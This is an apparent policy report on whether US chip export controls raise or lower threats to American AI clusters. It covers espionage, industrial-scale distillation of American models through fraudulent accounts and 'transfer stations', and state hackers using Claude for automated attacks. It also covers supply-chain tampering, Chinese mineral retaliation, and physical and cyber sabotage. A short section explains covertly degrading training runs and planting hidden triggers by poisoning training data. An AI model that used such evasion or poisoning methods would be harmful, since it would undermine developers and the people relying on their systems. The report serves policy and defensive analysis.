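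Together, the two Proofpoint reports make it plausible that export controls increase Chinese spying on companies that know how to make chips. They are much weaker evidence that denying chips leads to attacks on AI clusters. The victims in 2025 were Taiwanese chip companies and financial analysts, and the campaign against the American AI organization targeted people rather than a data center.

### Distillation, or copying abilities without the weights

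Chinese companies can get some of the benefit of an American model without breaking into anything. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This saves computing power because the stronger model's developer has already done much of the trial and error needed to teach a model to answer well. The copying developer still needs chips to train and run its own model, and it does not obtain the original model's weights.

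On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies had used billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies said Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.

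The companies hid their activity by spreading requests over many accounts and cloud services. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they also used a gray market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", and their systems automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one. The House committee cites a February 2026 case in which Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

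The agencies believed the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker claim than that Beijing ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as an attack on China's AI development.

The US government's explanation supports the view that scarcity drives copying. In its announcement, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, the NSA said distillation lets Chinese companies close the gap without paying the full cost of computing power, electricity and basic research. A company short of chips has good reason to use such a method.

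But companies with plenty of chips would also like to save that money. CyberScoop notes that AI companies commonly distill other systems in legitimate work, and Google reported that attempts to copy its Gemini models were not limited to China. The start date in late 2024 also has more than one possible explanation. Chip controls on China had been in place for two years by then, but American models had also become much better at reasoning, which made them more worth copying.

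Distillation could reduce the danger to clusters. A Chinese company that can learn much of what it wants by paying for a model's answers has less reason to risk breaking in. If American companies blocked distillation while chips remained scarce, stealing the weights would become relatively more attractive. Theft is also relatively more attractive when a company withholds a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026, because outsiders can't send it questions.

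Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, argued in an April 2026 memo that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as American companies got better at detecting and stopping distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But the companies that the agencies named in September continued distilling well into 2026. One of them, Z.AI, had taken billions of tokens from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's summary of the advisory.

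It is also unclear what law distillation breaks. Lohn finds it uncertain whether the main statutes on computer fraud, digital copyright and economic espionage apply. The House committee wants Congress to define adversarial distillation as a controlled transfer of technology, which would bring it into the export control system. For now, a company that uses a false account to query a model in Virginia has probably broken the provider's terms of service, but it hasn't necessarily exported anything that needs a license.

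### Hacking with American models and with Chinese ones

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models in a largely automated campaign, the attack with about 20 linked models that Lohn described. The hackers needed no AI chips of their own and no stolen weights, because Anthropic's service supplied the model and the computing power. Denying China chips couldn't have prevented the campaign, and it may have made an American model more appealing by holding back Chinese alternatives.

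If chip denial keeps Chinese models worse at hacking, some attackers may keep using American services, where the provider has a chance to spot suspicious requests and close their accounts. Remler points out that American companies have no such power over a Chinese model that hackers run on their own machines. The advantage to American defenders lasts only until attackers can download a model that is good enough.

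By the summer of 2026, some such models were useful to hackers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested two Chinese models with open weights, which anyone can download. On 70 short hacking tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released that June, did about as well as the best American models of February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model from November 2025.

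The attempts were also cheap. AISI estimates that one long run of GLM-5.2 on the simulated network cost about $46, compared with $85 for the Claude models it resembled. At that price, 10,000 runs would cost $460,000, which is within the budget RAND attributes to a criminal syndicate for a single operation. A real cluster would be harder to attack, since AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms.

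Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 study in which Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for the Firefox browser to work out how to exploit flaws that users' copies still had. It produced working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. An attack would have needed only one click from a victim, who could be an administrator browsing the web on the same computer that manages a cluster.

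*China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) describes a security firm's August report on a Chinese espionage group that was using AI to expand its collection of malware, which included seven families of tools for controlling computers remotely. Lohn's April judgment that AI's boost to Chinese hacking was still mostly hypothetical is therefore out of date.

Zhipu's record is hard for supporters of chip denial to explain. The Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List in January 2025, so American suppliers need a license to sell to it. Zhipu has complained that it has too few chips to serve its users. Yet it went on to build the open model that AISI found most capable at hacking, while allegedly distilling American models. The shortage has limited how many customers Zhipu can serve, but hackers can download its models and run them on their own chips.

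### How far behind Chinese models are, and why

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models differ mainly because they measure different abilities. Most compare open models with closed ones, which is a reasonable stand-in because the best open models in 2026 have been Chinese and the best closed ones American.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of the best open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
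| DeepSeek, 2026, as quoted by Lawfare | Its own V4 model and the leading models | About 3 to 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and of earlier closed models | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 and of earlier closed models | 6 to 7 months |

AISI concluded that the gap in hacking ability was narrowing from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025. A chart in Remler's June 2026 report shows the gap widening on the CyBench benchmark. The chart combines scores from several testing methods and omits some newer Chinese models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, so AISI's more uniform tests are better evidence for the first half of 2026. AISI warned, however, that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that April. Epoch AI's October estimate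 suggests that the gap was still about half a year and had not kept shrinking.

All these estimates count from the release of American models. A developer already using a better model internally has a larger lead than estimated, and that model is also the one most worth stealing.

A half-year head start is useful to a well-run cluster, because its operator can use the best American model to look for flaws before Chinese hackers can run anything comparable. But many organizations take months to install patches. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the intelligence agencies of the United States and four allies that nobody can keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands any longer.

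It is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to chip denial. If better algorithms halve the computing power a model needs every eight months, the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, a tenfold disadvantage equals about 3.3 halvings, or roughly 27 months of progress. If the gap depended only on total computing power, China would therefore be more than two years behind instead of about six months. The comparison is crude, because the tenfold figure assumes that no advanced chips reach China and because no country puts all its chips into training one model. Still, China must be making up for much of its disadvantage somehow.

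Chatham House and FDD disagree about how DeepSeek succeeded. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British policy institute Chatham House, credits better algorithms and model designs, arguing that DeepSeek adapted to its lack of hardware and that chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint. FDD replies that DeepSeek's flagship models relied on chips bought before the controls or rented abroad. The House committee cites reports that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand banned Blackwell chips, and Just Security quotes the security expert Dmitri Alperovitch, who attributes part of China's rapid progress to distillation. DeepSeek's success is therefore poor evidence that clever engineering alone can replace chips. But for those defending a cluster in Virginia, a hacker's model poses much the same threat whether its abilities came from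 engineering, smuggling or distillation.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, makes a different objection. Its *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* argues that broad bans speed up China's own chip industry, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei instead. Its main example is Huawei's Ascend line, whose production moved from TSMC in Taiwan to mainland China after American restrictions. ITIF prefers controls on the machines that make chips, and the House committee agrees on that point.

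The Ascend example is weaker than it looks because some of Huawei's apparent progress at home came from evading the controls. In October 2024, researchers found a TSMC part inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, and the committee says TSMC had made nearly three million of these parts for a Chinese company that passed them on to Huawei. FDD is also right that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. But the controls may still have made that effort more urgent, as ITIF claims.

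If ITIF is right, chip denial would protect American clusters for some years and then stop working, because China could run whatever it stole on chips that Washington cannot withhold. If FDD is right, the shortage will last longer. On present numbers, FDD and the House committee have the stronger case on scale, since Huawei's estimated output for 2025 was half the number of H200s that Washington was prepared to let into China. But Chatham House is right that limiting chips has not kept China from having strong models.

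### Causes that overlap

Nobody can observe what Chinese hackers would have done without US chip restrictions. They were taking American technology long before the restrictions began. Lohn traces the practice back more than twenty years, to the Titan Rain attacks on the US government and defense contractors. The first AI chip controls took effect less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so any increase in spying on AI companies since then could be a response to the controls, to the sudden commercial value of AI, or to both.

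OpenAI and Anthropic also don't offer their services in China, which gives spies a reason to steal a model even if Chinese companies have plenty of chips. Proofpoint's 2024 report and Lohn's testimony both concern access to AI technology more than to chips, so they offer little evidence on whether selling China more chips would reduce the danger.

Some of China's chip shortage is by choice. The United States began allowing H200 sales case by case in January 2026, and according to the House committee, China approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate in April that China had not bought any of the chips. Lohn attributes this to a policy of supporting Chinese chip makers even if that causes short-term shortages. A Chinese developer that distills an American model because it lacks chips may therefore be responding to Chinese policy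 as well as American policy.

The H200 sales could eventually provide a better test. If several hundred thousand of the chips reached China and attempts to steal from American AI companies then fell, that would support the view that scarcity drives theft. The distillation campaigns continued after January, but this is weak evidence against that view if hardly any chips had arrived. Analysts would also have to account for better defenses and new American models over the same period, and they could count only detected attempts.

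## Foreign equipment in domestic clusters, and retaliation against export controls

Chip export controls may give China a stronger motive to break into American clusters. They have also led China to restrict some exports to the United States, where data centers depend on Chinese factories for part of their equipment. An operator that keeps every hacker out may still install a battery controller that someone altered at the factory, or wait months for a part because China hasn't approved its export.

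### What a cluster buys from China

In a hardware supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a component before the operator installs it, usually to create a hidden way in. IAPS lists cables, cooling and power systems as possible targets. It considers Chinese components especially risky but warns that products made elsewhere may also be vulnerable. An operator can defend against tampering by inspecting what it buys and choosing suppliers carefully. These measures don't help if the supplier or its government stops deliveries. To prepare for that, the operator needs stockpiles and a second supplier.

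China's importance varies greatly from one component to another.

| Component | Main sources for American operators | What an altered one might do | What a halt in Chinese deliveries might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | Mostly imports, chiefly from countries other than China | Little, unless it has electronic monitors or switches | Lengthen waits that are already long |
| Backup generators | Mainly American, European and Japanese makers | Fail to start, if someone altered the controller | Delay some parts |
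| Batteries | Chinese companies make most of the world's lithium-ion cells | Cut off backup power through a networked controller | Leave few alternatives in the short run |
| Cooling and building controls | Mainly American, European and Japanese brands, often with Chinese parts inside | Let the servers overheat | Cause shortages of motors, fans and circuit boards |
| Server management parts | Mostly Taiwanese controller chips, on boards from several countries | Give an intruder control beneath the operating system | Delay new servers |
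| Optical transceivers | Chinese companies make more than half | Interrupt traffic, or perhaps copy it | Leave accelerators idle |

Optical transceivers are the clearest case of dependence on foreign equipment inside the computing hall. At each end of a fiber-optic cable, they convert electrical signals into light and back. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that Chinese companies supply nearly two-thirds of the world's transceivers. The headline of *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) gives 56 percent. The figures may differ partly because analysts count different things. Counterpoint's figures for 2025 put China at about two-thirds of shipments but about 60 percent of revenue from models for data communication, according to *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터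 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026).

China depends on foreign suppliers too, since its transceiver makers buy some of their most advanced optical parts abroad, as Kwon also reports. If the Chinese government cut off American data centers, it would hurt some of its own most successful exporters and might lose access to those parts.

### Tampering that is documented and tampering that is feared

Capable states can alter equipment before it is delivered, and the best-documented cases are American and Israeli. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency described how its staff intercepted shipments of network equipment, installed surveillance devices and sent the shipments on to the buyers. In September 2024, pagers that Israel had packed with explosives blew up in the hands of Hezbollah members in Lebanon.

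The public evidence against China is weaker. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on server boards made for Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. In 2019 federal officials diverted a large Chinese-made transformer, bound for a substation in Colorado, to a national laboratory for examination, but they never published what they found.

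In May 2025, Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. An inverter turns the direct current from batteries or solar panels into the alternating current that most equipment uses. A hidden radio could let someone bypass the owner's firewall, but the manufacturer may also have used it for maintenance and left it out of the documents. Reuters also reported that someone in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, leading to a dispute between two suppliers. That shows a supplier can switch off equipment it has sold, although it isn't evidence of an attack by the Chinese government.

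No Chinese supplier is publicly known to have tampered with equipment in an American AI cluster. This is only mildly reassuring, because operators could easily miss a few altered parts in a large cluster. Suppose a cluster has 300,000 transceivers and an attacker has altered 30 of them. If the operator takes apart a random 1 percent, or 3,000, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered unit is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent, and inspectors would still have to recognize the alteration.

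An attacker who wants to steal data through a transceiver has to get the data out of the building. Making the transceiver fail at a chosen moment would be simpler, and thousands of failures at once could stop a training run. A supplier that can send firmware updates later may not need to alter the hardware in advance.

Buying from friendly countries doesn't remove the risk either. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in server-management firmware from AMI, an American company. The flaw was apparently accidental, but it could give an intruder as much control over a server as a deliberate backdoor.

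### The ICTS rules

BIS can use the information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules to keep an altered component out of Virginia. The rules rest on Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in May 2019 under his emergency economic powers. BIS administers them through a separate office.

A review of a particular transaction goes roughly as follows:

1. BIS establishes that the technology has a link to a "foreign adversary", a list that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It is enough that a company under such a country's ownership, control or jurisdiction designed, made or supplied the item.
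2. BIS assesses the risk. It looks for an undue risk of sabotage to communications technology in the United States, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.
3. After consulting other departments, BIS issues an initial decision. The companies normally have 30 days to dispute it or to offer safeguards.
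4. BIS consults the departments again, then allows the transaction, forbids it or allows it on conditions.

BIS can also write a rule for a whole class of products. In June 2024 it banned software from the Russian security firm Kaspersky through a company-specific decision, and in January 2025 it issued a general rule restricting Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars.

A "transaction" under these rules can be a purchase, an import, an installation or continued use. BIS could therefore stop the owner of a cluster in Virginia from installing a Chinese battery controller, or from continuing to accept its updates. But the rules apply much more clearly to a networked controller than to a plain electrical transformer, which is hardly communications technology.

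### The measure that Commerce shelved

The Commerce Department drafted a measure to restrict sales of Chinese equipment for American data centers. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had put it on hold, along with a ban on China Telecom's US operations and other measures against Chinese technology (carried in The Standard as *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*). Two of Reuters' sources said the measures were meant to keep China from exploiting sensitive American data and positioning itself to sabotage critical infrastructure.

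The sources connected the decision to a trade truce that Trump and Xi Jinping reached in October 2025, in which China agreed to delay new controls on rare earths, metals needed to make strong magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. After the truce, officials told staff in the office responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia", neither of which is a major supplier of data center equipment. In January, Commerce removed the head of the office.

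David Feith, who served in both Trump administrations, warned that American data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty". The Commerce Department replied that it was using its powers against risks from foreign technology. Because the department never published the measure, outsiders can't tell which components it covered, whether it applied to equipment already in use, or how much safer it would have made a cluster.

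### Import control through the FCC

The government then turned to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, for some of this work. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) describes an apparent shift from the ICTS rules to this list. Zhou's *Small Agency, Big Reach* (2026) relays a Chinese institute's explanation that many of Commerce's tools are too provocative and harm American companies too much.

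Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains how the FCC's Covered List works as an import control. Most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get it. Models the FCC authorized earlier remain legal, so a company can keep importing an old model while a new version is barred. A cluster operator that keeps buying the same controller may therefore be unaffected for years.

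In July 2026, the FCC voted to bar new devices containing key hardware from Chinese companies on the list, such as Huawei and ZTE, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026). The ban could keep some altered parts out of new equipment, but it doesn't apply to Chinese suppliers that aren't on the list.

Six days later, the FCC (2026) added foreign-made power inverters to its Covered List. The security agencies had found that foreign firms might "turn off the inverters or use them to collect and exfiltrate data". *FCC Narrows Covered List Restrictions on Foreign Power Inverters* (Casper, 2026) reports that the FCC narrowed the restriction within a month. It now covers only inverters that work in parallel with the grid and have, or can accept, a remote connection. The reasoning was that an inverter with no connection to the grid generally can't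 endanger the wider power system.

A rule based on that reasoning protects the grid better than it protects a cluster. An operator that stores power in large batteries and sometimes sells it back to the utility would need the restricted kind of inverter. The inverters in a backup system that only feeds the operator's own servers would probably be exempt, and so are standalone rectifiers, which turn alternating current into direct current. A failure in either could shut down the whole cluster, even though it might not affect anyone else on the grid.

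The inverter restriction also applies to inverters from friendly countries. A product counts as foreign unless it meets the government's test for domestic products, which generally requires assembly in the United States and domestic parts that make up more than 65 percent of component costs. A German manufacturer needs an exemption just as a Chinese one does, and must usually present a plan to manufacture in the United States. The restriction is meant to prevent tampering, but it can also delay the supply of safe equipment.

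The US government hesitated most over restricting transceivers, the equipment for which it depends most on China. In August 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on new Chinese transceiver models to prevent data theft, malware and disruption at data centers. Officials hoped to publish the ban that year but could still drop it, according to *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (Gulf Times, 2026). Counterpoint warned that a ban would make companies such as Amazon and Microsoft pay more and get less use out of their expensive accelerators. Kwon and Lee and Cheng (2026), in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*, both report that the FCC left transceivers out of the new equipment rules it completed in September.

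### How China answered with its own export licenses

Since 2023, China has used its own export licensing system to restrict minerals that chip makers and equipment makers need. Several of these measures came soon after American ones.

| Chinese measure | What came shortly before | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023: licenses for gallium and germanium | Dutch limits on chip-making machines, nine months after the first US controls on AI chips | In force |
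| December 3, 2024: ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | New US controls on advanced memory and chip-making tools, one day earlier | Suspended to January 27, 2027 |
| April 4, 2025: licenses for seven rare earths | Sweeping US tariffs, two days earlier | In force |
| October 9, 2025: five more rare earths, and foreign products containing Chinese ones | A US rule extending export restrictions to companies that listed firms own by half or more, ten days earlier | Suspended to January 10, 2027 |

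The October 2025 measures were the broadest. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that they would have applied to products made outside China with Chinese rare earths, a kind of control the United States had long used for semiconductors. They also called for case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with potential military uses. They covered some lithium-battery and graphite materials, which matter for backup power. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) also lists industrial diamonds.

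These minerals reach a cluster indirectly. Gallium goes into power electronics and the lasers in some optical equipment, and germanium into optical fiber. Chip factories use yttrium, one of the seven rare earths China put under export controls in April 2025, to coat the inside of etching machines. Dysprosium and terbium help magnets in electric motors withstand heat.

China's mineral controls interrupted supplies. Gallium and yttrium became much more expensive outside China, and in May 2025 Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week because it lacked rare-earth magnets. But no American AI cluster is publicly known to have opened late or stopped working because of the controls. A chip contains very little of these materials, so manufacturers can stockpile some of what they need, and they would probably pay a high price for a few kilograms rather than let a factory stand idle. A long embargo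 could still do serious damage, especially to machines and parts with only one qualified supplier.

### Whether US controls cost domestic clusters some security

Export controls could plausibly weaken protection at home by provoking retaliation. The United States extended its export restrictions in September 2025, and China responded with the October mineral controls. Washington then accepted a truce, and the Commerce Department set aside the measure that would have kept some Chinese equipment out of American data centers. Zhou says the September rule "nearly caused negotiations to collapse". Wendy Cutler, a former US trade official, told Reuters that China's power over rare earths "ties the president's hands".

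Shah and Feldman also attribute the shelving to a wish not to antagonize Beijing after the dispute over rare earths. But export controls were only part of that dispute. China imposed its April 2025 license requirements in response to tariffs, and those requirements already gave it much of its bargaining power. The September rule also extended existing restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies in many industries, so it was much broader than a control on AI chips. Reuters' sources said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had delayed the data center measure and others for much of 2025, before the truce, so the measure might have stalled anyway.

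China's threats haven't stopped every American restriction since then. On November 17, 2026, its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures over the new US rule on remote access to chips, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), but the rule took effect two days later. A week after the warning, China nevertheless extended its suspension of the mineral curbs on the United States, as Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports. The extension lasts only two months, so China can threaten to restore the curbs in the next round of talks.

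Defenders of export controls reply that China wanted this leverage long before the chip dispute. Rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped in 2010 after a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese patrol ships. In a 2020 speech, Xi said that China should make international supply chains more dependent on it to deter foreign governments from cutting it off. On this view, China would have used its leverage in a later dispute anyway, and giving up chip controls would have left American data centers just as dependent on China.

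The reply is convincing about where China's leverage came from but less so about when China used it, because two of the four measures in the table followed new US export restrictions within ten days. US export controls probably did contribute to the loss of the Commerce measure, and so left domestic clusters less protected, though nobody outside the government can say by how much. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, complained that Washington was trying to escape China's hold over rare earths while letting China gain a new one over data centers. A government would have less to fear from retaliation if it found other suppliers for batteries and transceivers before tightening chip controls. IAPS proposes that Commerce begin by mapping which components come from China, with help from the Defense and Homeland Security departments.

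### China's suspicion of American chips

China has raised the same fears about American equipment. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. The US government had agreed weeks earlier to let H20 sales resume. The regulator published no technical evidence. It cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, and said that American experts had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

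That November, Reuters reported that China had told new data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. The order also covered AMD and Intel chips, so suspicion of the H20 can't fully explain it. Beijing also wanted guaranteed customers for Chinese chip makers, which the order provided.

American proposals have given some grounds for the suspicion. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a location-verification mechanism before they could be exported. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to impose this requirement. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

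The simplest location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that only that chip can produce. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. If a chip that was supposed to be in Singapore was in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, it would need at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner, unless someone has extracted the chip's secret key. The method is too coarse to distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just across the border.

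Such a check doesn't require spyware or an off switch. But a Chinese buyer can't easily prove that the firmware does nothing beyond the check, and an American buyer has the same difficulty with a Chinese transceiver. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought smugglers might divert to China. The authorities were enforcing export law, but a Chinese security official could reasonably take this as proof that the US government is willing to alter equipment on its way to a customer.

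Location checks might affect clusters in Virginia too. The bill covers only exports, but a chip maker would probably rather build one design than two, so the same function could end up in chips sold at home. A function that only signs a reply adds little danger. A remote off switch, which the bill as introduced didn't require, would add much more, because anyone who stole its key could shut down chips in the United States as well as exported ones. Nvidia made this argument in August 2025, calling such switches a gift to hackers. By December it had built a location check as software that customers could choose to install, so an operator in Virginia could leave it out.

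## Sabotage, physical attack and campaigns against construction

A state that wants to stop an American cluster can disrupt its power or cooling, sabotage a training run, or attack it with a drone, all without a hidden switch in the chips. It can also try to turn local residents against the project before construction begins. Export licensing can affect these threats only indirectly, by changing what a rival is able to do or how much it wants to do it.

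### Power, cooling and control systems

A cluster turns nearly all its electricity into heat. Racks of AI accelerators draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. If a 120-kilowatt rack had 100 kilograms of water in its cooling loop and the loop stopped carrying heat away, the water would warm by about 0.29 degrees Celsius per second, or 30 degrees in less than two minutes. The servers would normally shut themselves down before they were damaged, but the training run would stop.

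Small industrial computers called operational technology control pumps, valves and circuit breakers, and attackers have learned to reach them. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) reports that in October 2026 someone broke into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, forcing the affected stores to throw away food.

The most serious public warning about such systems in the United States concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to CISA, the group broke into the ordinary computer networks of organizations that run critical infrastructure, mainly in communications, energy, transportation and water. CISA, the NSA and the FBI thought its choice of targets didn't fit normal spying, and concluded "with high confidence" that it was preparing to move from those networks to the operational technology and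 disrupt it. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024) warned that the resulting attacks could endanger people's physical safety.

The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) reports that by February 2024 the intruders had kept their access for at least five years, and that the FBI identified about 200 compromised organizations. One was a small-town utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the group stayed for ten months. In May 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported that a new CISA web page described Chinese malware and access points already in place across critical infrastructure.

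The break-ins are well established, but their purpose is the agencies' judgment. The four sectors don't include data centers themselves, but a cluster in Virginia buys its electricity, and often its water, from a utility. Batteries can power a site for minutes and generators can power it for as long as the fuel lasts, so a short blackout might do little harm. A long blackout or damage to the water supply would be harder to withstand. The American Security Project points out that most water systems near the big data center clusters are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with very few IT staff. In November 2023, Iranian hackers forced one such utility, in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, to run its equipment by hand.

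Attackers can also target the data center itself. The Harris brothers of Gladstone AI heard about an attempt at sabotage as well as a theft from an American AI data center. According to TIME, the saboteurs targeted one component, which the brothers don't name, and success would have taken the entire facility offline for months. The brothers also describe a possible attack that could close a $2 billion data center for six months to a year and would cost as little as $20,000, only twice the budget RAND gives a lone professional hacker.

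The brothers redacted the method, so outsiders can't check their cost estimate, and the published account doesn't identify the attackers in the failed attempt. The estimate of months is easier to believe, because many of the parts are on back order for years and China could hold up replacements made in its factories. In 2024, hackers associated with Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data center that served the Russian military and Russian energy and telecommunications companies. If the attackers' claim is true, a cyberattack can do damage on the scale the brothers describe.

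### Spoiling a training run

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how hackers or insiders could degrade training so that the finished model is merely mediocre, which would be less conspicuous than turning off the cluster. The paper compares this sabotage to Stuxnet, the malware that secretly damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Training is unpredictable even without interference, so a developer with a disappointing model may blame its own methods.

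Tampering with the training data could have a similar effect. Help Net Security cites research in which the number of bad samples needed to corrupt a language model hardly grew with the size of the training set. Lohn cites research that used 250 documents, which would be one in 40 million in a collection of 10 billion, but those documents only planted a hidden trigger. Making the whole model worse would probably take many more, and the developer would be more likely to notice them.

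Sabotaging a model gives the attacker nothing to run or sell, so it suits a state that wants to slow a rival down. No government is publicly known to have done this to a leading AI developer, but that is weak reassurance because a successful operation would look like bad luck.

### The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centers

The best evidence on physical attack comes from the Persian Gulf. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran retaliated with missiles and drones. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to the Uptime Institute, an industry body cited in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

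Accounts differ on what the drones hit. Kahn (2026), in Fortune, and the American Security Project both wrote that Iran struck all three sites. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026), AWS said that the two Emirati data centers were "directly struck" and that a drone landed near the one in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike. AWS was in the best position to know, so there were most likely two direct hits and one near miss. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site for its role in supporting American forces, according to Brookings (2026). That may well be true too, since the drone could have missed its target.

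Later attacks add to the confusion. Drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain a second time on March 23 (The National, 2026). Around the start of April, Bahraini civil defense teams put out a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack. The interior ministry didn't name the company, but a source told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's operations, according to *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026). An article that describes a direct hit in Bahrain could therefore be accurate about the April attack but not about March 1.

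AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of data centers meant to fail independently, so a customer with copies in two zones should survive the loss of one. On March 1, two of the three zones in the Emirates went offline. The drones damaged the buildings and cut the power, and in some places water from the fire suppression systems ruined more equipment. Banking, payments, food delivery and ride sharing all suffered, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

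Separate zones protect well against accidents. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given week, and the failures are independent, two particular zones will fail in the same week about once in a million weeks. That estimate doesn't apply when an enemy targets both, because the failures are no longer independent. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, attributes the failure of the usual redundancy to the simultaneous damage.

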